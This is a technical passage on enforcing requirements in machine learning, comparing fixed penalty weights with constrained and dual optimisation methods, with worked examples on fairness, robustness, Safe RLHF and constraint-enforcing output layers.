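Even if a suitable penalty weight exists, the developer has to find it, and each attempt takes a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most half of its weights to remain active (at least 50 per cent sparsity). A developer might need this to fit a model onto a phone. They penalised the active share, first trying one very low and one very high penalty weight. They then kept trying the value halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the two that had come closest to the target, until the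 active share was within one percentage point of 50.

| Run | Penalty weight | Share of the network active (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0 |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9 |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5 |

Seven runs are easy to do with a network this small, but they would be very expensive with a large language model. The experiment makes the search look somewhat harder than it had to be, because the second run already met the requirement. The sixth came within about three points of the limit, and the seventh was half a point over. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96 per cent in every run, so getting closer to 50 per cent brought no visible benefit. Getting closer would matter more in a harder task, where removing too much of the network makes it less accurate.

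In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) found less regular behaviour in a larger network trained on photographs. As they raised the penalty weight through several orders of magnitude, more than 80 per cent of the network stayed active, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40 per cent. A developer who needed 60 per cent would have to try many penalty weights near the drop, without knowing whether any of them would produce that share.

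In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half of them in class 0. They deliberately set a requirement that conflicts with the labels: the average predicted probability of class 0 had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest pushed it to about 75 per cent or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adaptive method, which raises the weight while the model violates the requirement and lowers it when the model more than meets it. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes brought the average to 70 per cent. The resulting model was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed-penalty model that came closest to the target.

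This is good evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a penalty weight, but it doesn't show that every penalty weight fails. The adaptive method settled on a weight of 1.83, between two neighbouring values in the sweep, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep may well find a weight that hits the target. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from overshooting, since the penalised model reached 75 per cent when 70 would have been enough.

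Tests on other systems also suggest that results depend on the penalty's weight. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes training a language model with 7 billion parameters on a helpfulness score minus a weighted harm score. Of seven fixed weights, 0.01 and 0.5 were too low and 5, 10 and 100 were too high, each improving one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than an adaptive weight. However, the adaptive method was the researchers' own, and they tried no fixed weights between 1 and 2. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) describes a network trained to both classify and reconstruct handwritten digits. Changing the fixed weight by a factor of ten greatly changed the network's behaviour.

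Searching for good penalty weights takes much longer with several requirements, because the weights interact. Trying seven values for each of three weights in every combination takes 343 training runs. A weight that works for one network may fail for another, because the right weight depends on the scale of the loss and the units of the requirement.

Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability. If a company raises a limit, anyone who reads the specification can see that it has relaxed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. A company can guard against this by writing down the limit and testing every finished model against it, if it is willing to reject an accurate model that fails.

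### Whether the requirement carries over to new data

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, repeat the objection that learning theory's guarantee covers only the total of loss and penalty. Invented figures with a weight of 1 show what could go wrong:

| | Loss | Rate of harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| New data | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

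The total is the same on new data as on the training examples, but if the limit on the rate of harm is 0.05, the system's rate on new data is three times the limit. This requires the loss to be lower on new data than on the training examples, which is unusual. If the loss is at least as high on new data and the total rises by no more than $\epsilon$, the rate of harm can rise by at most $\epsilon/w$.

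There is also a common condition under which each part generalises separately. It is called uniform convergence, and Chamon and colleagues assume it for their own method. It says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of a quantity over $N$ examples is within some distance $\zeta$ of its expected value, for every model in the class at once. A finite VC dimension $d$ is enough. For a quantity between 0 and 1, they give the distance as

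$$\zeta=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[1+\log\frac{4(2N)^{d}}{\delta}\right]}$$

If this holds for the loss and for the rate of harm, both carry over to new data, however the developer trained the model. The objection therefore applies to a guarantee that covers only the total, but under the usual condition it is no reason to prefer constraints to penalties. A penalty still doesn't ensure that the rate of harm is below the limit on the training data.

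Having too few examples can be a bigger problem. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 come from a small group, and its model has a VC dimension of 10. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, $\zeta$ is about 0.04 for all applicants but 0.29 for the group. In the worst case the bound allows, the group's true refusal rate would be 29 percentage points above the measured one, though the real difference is probably much smaller. Chamon and colleagues warn that a shortage of examples from minorities can make it hard to impose requirements on their behalf. This applies to constraints as much as to penalties.

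### Tasks that no fixed weighting of rewards solves

In reinforcement learning, designers often give an agent a separate reward for each thing it should do, then add the rewards up with fixed weights. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple task for which this does not work. An agent has to monitor two regions. From its base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base.

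The solution is to toss a coin at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places. Now suppose the designer pays a reward of 1 for each step at the base, $w_1$ for each step in region 1 and $w_2$ for each step in region 2:

- **Both weights are below 1.** The agent earns most by being at the base as often as possible, which is every second step. That leaves half of its time for two regions that need two-thirds.
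- **The larger weight is above 1.** The agent earns most by staying in that region for good.
- **One weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower.** The agent earns most by never visiting the region with the lower weight.
- **Both weights are exactly 1.** Every step earns 1, so all policies are equally good.

The right policy is among the best only in the last case, where it earns the same reward as a policy that never leaves region 1. The difficulty differs slightly from the one in the cosine problem. Here the shares of time always add up to 1, so the trade-off is flat, with no bulge, and the weights make either an extreme policy best or all policies equally good. The choice between a fast and a slow route had the same structure at a crash penalty of exactly 2,000.

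Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be common. With a single reward, there is always a best policy that involves no chance, but tasks with limits often require the agent to vary its behaviour at random. Their method keeps adjusting the penalty weights while the agent works, so that the agent moves on when it has neglected another region for too long.

### What penalties are good for

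These objections don't apply to penalties that express preferences. A designer balancing a smooth ride against a short journey may have no threshold in mind for either, and would have to invent one to use a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements.

Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a moderately tuned penalty often gives acceptable results. Using one instead of an adaptive method saves little computing time, since runs with the adaptive method took only 5 and 2 per cent longer in their two experiments. It can save more effort, because adaptive methods have difficulties too. On the cosine problem, the plain adaptive method fails to settle on $\pi/6$, and they had to damp the changes in the weight to make it work.

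*Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why penalties often work well in classical statistics. Under certain conditions, the multiplier tends towards zero as the sample grows, so the constraint hardly affects the solution and even a moderate penalty gives a result close to it. The paper adds that this reasoning may fail in deep learning, where a model can have many more parameters than there are observations.

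Finally, a developer can penalise only the part of $G$ that exceeds the limit:

$$\min_\theta \; F(\theta)+w\,\max\big(0,\;G(\theta)-c\big)$$

The limit is now part of the formula, and going further below it does not reduce the penalty. On the cosine problem, the total is 0.87 at $\pi/6$ and $0.5w$ at $\pi/2$, so every weight above about 1.73 gives the right answer. Any weight above 0.75 selects the right loan model. If the designer of the driving agent penalises the average crash rate in this way, any weight above 2,000 leads to the best policy within the limit, which takes the fast route on one trip in ten. However, she cannot give this penalty as an ordinary reward after each action, because it depends on the average over all trips.

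Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical methods of this kind from their criticism. The exemption matters because *FSNet* (2025) describes fixed-weight penalties on violations as a popular way to handle constraints when training neural networks. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) gives a condition under which every weight above the Lagrange multiplier yields exactly the constrained solution. The convex example meets this condition, so any weight above 2 gives the constrained solution. Because the cosine problem does not meet it, that problem needs a weight of 1.73 even though its multiplier is 0.58.

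Even a weight that is large enough in theory may fail in practice, because gradient descent does not always find the lowest total. With a weight of 2 on the cosine problem, a search starting at $x=1.2$ moves away from the limit and ends at $\pi/2$. Very large weights can also make the calculation numerically unstable. The classical remedy is to solve a series of problems with increasingly heavy penalties, often on the square of the violation. In the convex example, a squared penalty with a weight of 9 gives $x=1.1$ and a weight of 99 gives $x=1.01$, so the answer approaches the limit but always slightly exceeds it.

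In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a penalty for exceeding a limit on the average harmfulness of their answers. Human evaluators preferred their model's answers to those of existing methods in about 60 per cent of comparisons. The researchers had also replaced the model that scores harm, so the penalty may not be the only reason for the improvement.

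They also offer a guarantee for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Breaking the limit can gain at most $R_{\max}$, so with a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy never exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$. If rewards go up to 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the weight must be at least 1,000. In practice, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate weight without taking $R_{\max}$ into account, so the theorem does not establish that their trained models stay within the limit.

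## Making a requirement a constraint on learning

Instead of guessing a weight for each requirement, a developer can state the limit and let the training procedure find the weight. With $m$ average requirements, the problem becomes

$$P^\star=\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_0}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big[\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m$$

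Here $\ell_0$ is the ordinary loss, and each requirement has its own measure $\ell_i$, source of cases $\mathcal{D}_i$ and limit $c_i$. For a lender, $\mathcal{D}_0$ might be all applicants and $\mathcal{D}_1$ the women among them who would repay, with $\ell_1$ equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. $P^\star$ is the lowest ordinary loss that any model within the limits can have.

Chamon's slides separate two difficulties. The statistical one is whether a model that meets the limits on the sample also meets them on new data. The computational one is whether a computer can find such a model. Gradient descent can usually make a network more accurate from any starting point, but no simple operation turns an unfair network into the nearest fair one.

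Since nobody can compute the expected values exactly, success has to include a tolerance. Chamon and colleagues require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model satisfies two conditions on new data:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_0}[\ell_0]-P^\star\big|\le\epsilon_0+\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}[\ell_i]\le c_i+\epsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

A model that meets the first condition is near-optimal, and one that meets the second is near-feasible. Enough data can make $\epsilon$ arbitrarily small. $\epsilon_0$ is a fixed loss of quality caused by the model class's limited flexibility, and it appears only in the first condition. Limited flexibility may therefore reduce accuracy, but it does not loosen the limits.

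### Whether meeting the limits on the sample is enough

The obvious method is to replace every expected value with an average over examples and choose the model with the smallest average loss among those that meet the limits on the sample. According to a theorem Chamon and Ribeiro presented in 2020, this method works whenever ordinary learning does, and the number of examples needed from each source grows exactly as in ordinary learning. They concluded that constrained and unconstrained learning are equally hard.

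The later paper with Paternain and Calvo-Fullana contains a counterexample with only two models. Each model multiplies two inputs by weights $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and adds the results. Model A has weights $(1,1)$ and model B has weights $(1,0)$. The loss is the absolute value of the output, so an output of zero is perfect.

Half of the inputs have the form $(\tau,-\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a random number between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. On these, model A outputs zero and model B outputs $\tau$, whose average size is $\tfrac14$. The other half have the form $(0,\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and $\tfrac14$. On these, model A outputs $\alpha$, which averages $\tfrac18$, and model B outputs zero. The expected losses are therefore

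$$\text{A: }\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times\tfrac18=\tfrac1{16}\qquad\qquad\text{B: }\tfrac12\times\tfrac14+\tfrac12\times0=\tfrac18$$

There are two requirements:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\theta_1+\tau\theta_2]\le-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}[\theta_2-\tau\theta_1]\le1$$

Since $\tau$ averages zero, both models meet the limits, and model A is the right choice. But in a sample, the average of $\tau$, written $\bar\tau$, is practically never exactly zero. Model A's two measured values are $-1+\bar\tau$ and $1-\bar\tau$, so it breaks the first limit if $\bar\tau$ is positive and the second if $\bar\tau$ is negative. Model B's values are $-1$ and $-\bar\tau$, which always meet both limits. The method therefore picks model B, which has twice the loss, however many examples the developer collects.

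The example uses the same values of $\tau$ for both requirements. If each had its own sample, model A would survive a quarter of the time, when the first average happened to be negative and the second positive, so the method would still be far from reliable.

The example works because model A meets both limits exactly. If both limits were looser by 0.01, model A would pass in more than 99.9 per cent of samples of 10,000. A developer could also loosen only the limits used on the sample. Chamon and colleagues consider this, but point out that it may admit models that break the real limits and that the right amount of loosening is hard to estimate. Conversely, if the limits are strict, it may be that no model meets them on the sample even though some model meets them in reality.

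Model B does comply, so the method fails here on performance. The counterexample still refutes the general claim made in 2020. In slides, Chamon now makes the more cautious claim that, under additional conditions, constrained learning is "essentially as hard" as ordinary learning.

### Letting the procedure adjust the weights

The proposed alternative, the dual method, gives each requirement a Lagrange multiplier $\mu_i$, a weight that starts at zero and changes during training. Let $F(\theta)$ be the average loss on the sample and $G_i(\theta)$ the measured value of requirement $i$. The method repeats these steps:

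1. Train a model to minimise $F(\theta)+\sum_i\mu_i\,\big(G_i(\theta)-c_i\big)$ with the current multipliers.
2. Measure the violation $G_i(\theta)-c_i$ of each requirement. A negative value means slack.
3. Replace each $\mu_i$ with $\max\big(0,\;\mu_i+\eta\,(G_i(\theta)-c_i)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The first step is ordinary training with a penalty, so existing software can do it. The third step raises the weight on any requirement that the model violates and lowers it on any that the model meets with room to spare.

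Take the earlier problem of minimising $(x-2)^2$ subject to $x\le1$. For a multiplier $\mu$, the first step gives $x=2-\mu/2$. With a step size of 1, the method proceeds as follows:

| Round | Multiplier | $x$ | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The violation halves every time, and the multiplier approaches 2, which is the right weight. The developer never had to guess it.

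This method is based on duality. For any model that meets the limits, every term $\mu_i(G_i-c_i)$ is zero or negative, so the model's total is no larger than its loss. The lowest total in step 1 therefore cannot exceed the lowest loss of a compliant model. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this lower bound as high as possible. The bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, even if training the network is not a convex problem. In the example, the highest bound is 1, the same as the loss at $x=1$.

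In other problems a difference remains, called the duality gap. It appears with the three loan models from the discussion of penalties, which have error rates of 10, 13 and 14 per cent and gaps between groups of 8, 4 and 0 points. The limit is 4 points, so the second model is the most accurate one that complies. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 while the first model has the lowest total. At 0.6, the third model has the lowest total. Its gap is below the limit, so the multiplier falls back to 0.4, where the first model is lowest again. The method then alternates between the first and third models forever and never picks the second. The highest lower bound is 12 per cent and the best compliant model has an error rate of 13 per cent, so the duality gap is 1 point.

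### Why a flexible class of models helps

The later theorem of Chamon and colleagues gives conditions under which this gap is small. The losses must be bounded and must not change too abruptly with the model's output. Sample averages must be close to their expected values for every model in the class at once (uniform convergence). At least one model must meet all the limits with some slack, both in reality and on the sample. Finally, the class must be rich enough that, for any blend of its models, it contains a single model whose outputs differ from the blend's by at most a small amount $\nu$ on average.

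Suppose the lender used its first model for half of the applicants and its third for the other half, with each half representative of the whole. The combined rule would have an error rate of 12 per cent and a gap of 4 points, which meets the limit and beats the second model. If the class includes something close to this rule, the trade-off curve no longer bulges above the straight line between the first and third models. A class with only three models lacks such a rule, but a large neural network may be able to represent one.

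The proof uses this idea for classification with non-convex losses, where it needs two further conditions. First, no single input can have a positive probability, because otherwise the developer could not divide the cases finely enough. Photographs plausibly satisfy this condition, but a form with a few tick-box answers does not, since many applicants would give identical answers. Second, the set of blends must allow this kind of piecing together. If the losses are convex in the model's outputs, the theorem needs neither condition.

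Let $\hat D$ be the highest lower bound computed from the sample, $M$ the largest rate at which the losses change with the output, and $\zeta$ the largest sampling error among the loss and the requirements. The theorem's two main results are

$$|P^\star-\hat D|\le(1+\Delta)(M\nu+\zeta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}[\ell_i]\le c_i+\zeta_i$$

The second holds for at least one of the models with the lowest total at the best multipliers. The error therefore depends on the number of examples, the richness of the class and $\Delta$, the largest sum of the multipliers at the solution. When $\Delta$ is large, relaxing the limits slightly would improve performance a lot. Richer models reduce $\nu$ but usually need more examples to keep $\zeta$ small, so Chamon and colleagues suggest simpler models or looser limits when data are scarce.

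The usefulness of the bound depends heavily on the limits. For a loss between 0 and 1, a very rich class and a sampling error of 0.04, the computed value is within 0.06 of the truth if $\Delta$ is 0.5. If the best available slack is only 0.05, the theory guarantees only that $\Delta$ is at most 20. The bound then becomes 0.84, which is almost uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

The theorem does not cover the two-model example, because neither model has slack on the first requirement. The dual method does not solve the example either. If $\bar\tau$ is positive, the multiplier on the first requirement keeps rising until model B has the lower total, so the method eventually makes the same mistake. The counterexample shows that the older theorem was too general, but not that the newer method is better on such problems.

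### Whether the final model complies

A developer wants to deploy one model, usually the last one. The guarantee for the algorithm itself covers the value of the total at the end of training, but, as Chamon and colleagues state, it does not establish that the last model is near-optimal or even approximately satisfies the constraints. In the loan example, the first and third models tie at the best multiplier, 0.5, so training could end on the one that exceeds the limit by 4 points.

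They do prove a guarantee for a model drawn at random from all the rounds. On average, it exceeds each limit by at most the sampling error plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. In the loan example, choosing between the last two models at random gives an average gap of 4 points and an average error rate of 12 per cent. But the lender would have to store every model and draw one for each applicant, and it might have to explain to a rejected applicant that another draw would have approved the loan.

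Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, show that the problem also occurs in practice. They trained a small network to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records, with limits on how much its prediction could change if someone's recorded sex or race changed. After accuracy had settled, each limit but one was violated in 30 to 45 per cent of the training rounds. At least one was violated in 85 per cent of them, so a developer who stopped training at an arbitrary round would probably have got a model that broke a limit.

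They then prove that these violations must be small if the class of models is rich. They compare the network with the best function in a class without the network's limitations, and this ideal function meets every limit. At the best multipliers, the measured values of any model with the lowest total differ from the ideal function's by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\nu}$, so halving this bound requires a class that approximates the ideal four times as closely. Surprisingly, larger networks make it easier for the method to find a compliant model, in addition to fitting the data better as expected.

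The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. As the researchers gave the network more information about each person, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten. The last model also had about the same accuracy and nearly the same violations as a model chosen at random from the rounds. This supports the common practice of keeping the last model, although the evidence comes from one small network and one dataset.

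The proof has stricter conditions than the earlier one. The ordinary loss must be strongly convex in the model's outputs. The requirements must be convex, which excludes direct limits on a rate, such as the share of applications refused. No requirement may be nearly redundant given the others. The proof also uses true expected values instead of sample averages. Chamon's slides give a combined bound that includes the sampling error. In that bound, the permitted violation grows with both the difficulty of the limits and the lack of richness. A developer who needs to be sure about a particular model still has to test it.

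### What happened in the experiments

Chamon and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet18, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, it classified 85.4 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly. When an attacker could change every colour value by 1 per cent of its range, accuracy fell below 15 per cent. Adversarial training made the network up to four times as accurate under attack but reduced its accuracy on unaltered photographs.

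The constrained version minimised the loss on unaltered photographs, subject to a limit on the loss under attack. The resulting networks were considerably more robust than the ordinary network and did better on unaltered photographs than adversarially trained ones. Training took two to five times as many passes through the data as adversarial training, depending on how hard the limit was to meet.

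In one run, the multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, so the requirement dominated at first and had almost no influence later. To see what the early phase had achieved, the researchers continued training the constrained network on the ordinary loss alone. It lost some robustness but remained more robust than a network trained on the same loss from random starting values. So there are robust solutions that ordinary training tends to preserve once it is near them but seldom finds by itself. No fixed weight could have produced this shift in influence, though a developer could imitate it by scheduling the weight to start high and then drop.

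These results have weaknesses. An accuracy of 85.4 per cent is low for CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary network reached 95.3 per cent, and starting with a more accurate network might have changed the comparison. The test used one kind of attack with ten restarts, not the standard set of four attacks. The researchers also chose the limits on the loss, 0.1 and 0.4, by trial and error to reach particular levels of accuracy under attack. This tuning was still needed because a limit on the loss does not translate directly into a limit on accuracy.

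The second experiment trained a model to predict reoffending. The model's rate of such predictions for any racial group could exceed the overall rate by at most one percentage point. Gradient descent cannot work with a count of decisions, so the researchers replaced the count with a smooth curve when adjusting the parameters, but used the real count when adjusting the multipliers.

| On the test records | Unconstrained | Constrained |
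|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend, everyone | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Predicted to reoffend, Black defendants | 52.2% | About 40.4% |
| Predicted to reoffend, White defendants | 24.1% | 39.8% |

The rate for Black defendants fell from 13.8 points above the overall rate to 1.5 points above it. The limit was 1 point, so the model did not quite comply on new data. Accuracy fell only from 68 to 67 per cent, according to Chamon's slides. The theorem gives little assurance about this model, because a logistic classifier is a simple formula, far from rich in the required sense. The researchers report the same results for a small neural network.

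The constrained model met its limit partly by using race. Being Black raised the estimated chance of reoffending by almost 30 per cent in the unconstrained model and lowered it by 40 per cent in the constrained one. The constrained model also missed more of the Black defendants whom the records listed as reoffending. Chamon and colleagues consider some correction reasonable because the records depend on arrests. But an agency that also required race to make no difference to an individual prediction could not use this model. The procedure enforced the specified limit, which did not include other fairness criteria.

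Constraints can also apply to individual cases. In their 2020 paper, Chamon and Ribeiro predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary network changed its prediction for about 8 per cent of people when the researchers reversed their recorded sex. The researchers limited how much this reversal could change the prediction for each training example, using a separate multiplier for each person. The prediction then no longer depended on recorded sex for 99.9 per cent of the test cases. They acknowledge that hiding recorded sex from the network would have achieved as much.

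Almost 96 per cent of the multipliers were zero, which means that the limit made no difference for most people. The largest multipliers belonged disproportionately to people who were not White, were born outside the United States or were married. A developer can use the multipliers to find out whom a requirement affects most, and perhaps which other biases are connected with it.

### Returning no model at all

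The dual method always returns a model, even if the model breaks the requirement. *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed algorithms that do not always return one. The user states a limit and the largest acceptable probability of returning a model that breaks it. The algorithm uses one part of the data to find a promising candidate and the other part to test it. If the test does not show with enough confidence that the candidate complies, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

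For a rate of harm, a simple version of the test is

$$\text{measured rate}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}\;\le\;c$$

where $N$ is the number of held-out cases. With 600 cases and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the added margin is 0.05. If the limit is 10 per cent, a candidate with a measured rate of 4 per cent passes, since its upper bound is 9 per cent. One with a measured rate of 7 per cent fails, although its true rate may well be below the limit.

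Testing one model on held-out cases takes far fewer examples than a guarantee for the whole class of models. With a VC dimension of 10, the developer would need about 48,000 cases to get the same margin of 0.05 from the uniform convergence bound, because that bound covers every model that training might have chosen. The test covers only one model, chosen without looking at the held-out cases. It also does not require a rich class or a successful search, because it will probably reject the candidate if training fails to find a compliant model.

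However, the guarantee holds for only one attempt. Suppose a developer keeps producing candidates that are just above the limit and tests each on fresh data, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by mistake. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 64 per cent. Reusing the same held-out cases is no safer, because the developer learns from each rejection which candidates will pass.

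Testing a model and refusing it if it fails also has drawbacks. Cases used for the test are not available for training, and a lender without a new model has to keep using its old procedure, which may be worse. Refusing is still the right default in some applications. A developer can also combine the two approaches, using the dual method to find a candidate and a held-out test to decide whether to accept it.

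### When no model meets every limit

Developers can set limits that no model can meet all of, especially if different people wrote them. When this happens in the dual method, at least one violation never disappears, so its multiplier keeps growing. But a multiplier also grows for a long time when a limit is merely difficult to meet, and the developer cannot tell from the method which limit to change.

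*Resilient Constrained Learning*, by Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), proposes relaxing the limits during training. Each limit $c_i$ becomes $c_i+u_i$, and the developer chooses a function $h(u)$ that penalises relaxation. Training then minimises the loss plus $h(u)$, so it relaxes each limit until a little more relaxation would raise $h$ by as much as it lowered the loss. Each limit's multiplier measures how fast the loss falls as that limit is relaxed, so at the solution the slope of $h$ with respect to $u_i$ equals the multiplier for $c_i$.

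Suppose a lender wants to approve at least 60 per cent of applicants and have at most 2 per cent of approved loans default, but the lowest default rate its data allow is a twentieth of the approval rate, so approving 60 per cent means at least 3 per cent defaults. If the lender considers missing the approval target by 20 points as serious as exceeding the default limit by one point, and the penalty for each grows with the square of the miss, the compromise with the lowest total penalty is to approve 50 per cent with 2.5 per cent defaults. This relaxes each limit by half as much as would be needed if the other stayed fixed.

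The lender still had to decide how serious each relaxation was. With a squared cost and an average requirement, the method has the same solution as the squared penalty on violations described earlier. In the problem with $x\le1$, a cost of $9u^2$ relaxes the limit to 1.1, the same answer as a squared penalty with a weight of 9. The advantage is an explicit relaxed limit that somebody can read and reject. Automatic relaxation may be convenient for a preference about approval rates, but for a limit on collisions it would let the training procedure change a requirement that only people should change.

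### Constraints on language models

*Safe RLHF*, by Dai and others (2023), was an early application of the dual method to language models. Ordinary training on human ratings combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, so raters have to weigh one against the other. Dai and others collected separate judgements and trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then trained the language model to maximise the average helpfulness score subject to a limit on the average harm score, using a multiplier on the harm score that rose while the average was above the limit.

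This adaptive weight did better than the fixed weights it was compared with. But the limit applies to the average harm score over answers, and harmless answers score below zero, so many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. If 99 answers score −1 and one scores 90, the average is −0.09, which meets a limit of zero. A developer could instead limit the share of answers above a harm threshold, but the method would then have to handle a count, as in the recidivism experiment. Both limits rely on the harm model's score, which is only a proxy for harm.

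More recent results don't show whether language models need adaptive multipliers. Pandit and colleagues improved on existing methods by using a fixed penalty for exceeding an explicit limit, though their new harm model may explain part of the gain. Setting an explicit limit may therefore matter more than which of these methods enforces it.

### Unstable training, small groups and changed conditions

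The dual method requires developers to choose a step size instead of a weight, and they can also choose this badly. In the problem with $x\le1$, a step size of 1 brings the violation below 1 per cent of its starting value after seven adjustments, while a step size of 0.01 takes more than 900. With a step size of 4, the multiplier jumps between 0 and 4 and $x$ between 2 and 0, without ever settling. Developers therefore have to monitor the violation as well as the loss. Chamon's slides also recommend checking the product of each multiplier and its violation, which should end up close to zero.

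Ramirez and colleagues found that a wide range of step sizes can work in practice. Training a network to completion before each adjustment of the multipliers would take far too long, so developers usually adjust them after each pass through the data. The convergence guarantees don't cover this shortcut, though two papers, one by Chamon and Ribeiro and one by Chamon and colleagues, report good results with it. The additional computing time ranges from a few per cent in the experiments of Ramirez and colleagues to several times the usual amount for robust image recognition.

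Small groups are a more serious problem, because no optimisation method can make up for missing data. If a lender has 40 applicants from one group and the model refuses 10, the refusal rate is 25 per cent, but changing one decision moves it by 2.5 percentage points. A limit of one percentage point on the gap between this group's rate and the overall rate would then be almost meaningless, because training may satisfy it by changing one or two decisions that don't reflect how the model treats the group in general. The lender could collect more applications, set a wider limit or combine similar groups. A wider limit protects the group less, and combining groups can hide a difference between them.

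All the guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same sources as the examples. A delivery robot that meets a collision limit in a dry warehouse may exceed it on a wet floor, and the multiplier found in training on the dry floor can't be used to predict whether it will. The constrained formulation offers a partial remedy because each requirement can have its own source of data. The developer can set one limit for dry floors and another for wet ones, so that good results on one cannot compensate for collisions on the other. This works for conditions the developer has thought of and has data for.

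Attacks are harder to treat this way, because the distribution of attacked photographs changes whenever the network does, and the theorem assumes a fixed distribution. Chamon and colleagues leave this problem to separate work and limit their guarantee to attacks from a given distribution. They trained their networks against a five-step attack and tested them against a fifty-step one. The networks resisted it fairly well, but an attacker outside the laboratory can choose a different kind of change to the photographs.

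## Building requirements into the model, or checking them afterwards

Training a model with constraints usually brings it close to meeting them, but doesn't ensure that every output complies. A developer who needs that assurance can design the network so that it meets the constraints whatever its parameters are. Alternatively, the developer can add a separate mechanism that blocks forbidden actions, or prove or measure how well the finished system complies.

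### Output layers that cannot break a rule

Most classifiers already have a simple guarantee built in. Their last step turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so the output is a valid set of probabilities even before training.

The same idea works for other rules. Suppose a network processes an image of a traffic light and outputs 0.9 for "red" and 0.4 for "green". The light cannot be both, so the two numbers should sum to at most 1, but they sum to 1.3. An extra layer can subtract half of the excess from each, which gives 0.75 and 0.25, the closest permitted pair to the original. Two numbers that sum to at most 1 cannot both be above 0.5, so a system that attaches a label only when its number is above 0.5 can never label a light both red and green.

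For any rule of the form $a^\top y\le b$, where $y$ is the list of outputs, the layer computes

$$y'=y-\frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\max\big(0,\;a^\top y-b\big)$$

In the example, $a$ is $(1,1)$, $b$ is 1 and $\|a\|^2$, the sum of the squared coefficients, is 2. If the output already complies, the layer doesn't change it. Both $a$ and $b$ can depend on the input, so a car's top speed could depend on the road. Gradient descent can work through this formula, so the network learns to produce outputs that are still good after the correction.

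Min and Azizan (2024) extended the method to several rules at once in *HardNet*. It must be possible to satisfy all the rules together, no rule may be a combination of the others, and there can be no more rules than the network has outputs, though each rule can set both a lower and an upper limit. They also proved that if the original networks can approximate every function in some broad class, the networks with the layer can approximate every function in that class that obeys the rules.

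In one experiment, networks were trained on 50 points of a curve that had to stay out of certain regions, then tested over a wider range. An ordinary network had a mean squared error of 1.85 and broke the rules by up to 3.16. Adding a fixed penalty for violations raised these figures to 2.36 and 3.70. HardNet, which builds the rules into the model, had an error of 0.16 and no violations. Part of its advantage came from the rules themselves, which limited where the curve could go in places without training data.

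This method suits pointwise requirements, which one can check from a single input and its output. The diabetes requirement is an example if one network predicts the risk for all ten periods. *Pinet* (2025) handles any convex permitted set, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its members. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) also covers curved limits. It corrects the output repeatedly and, under certain mathematical conditions, brings it as close to compliance as the developer wants.

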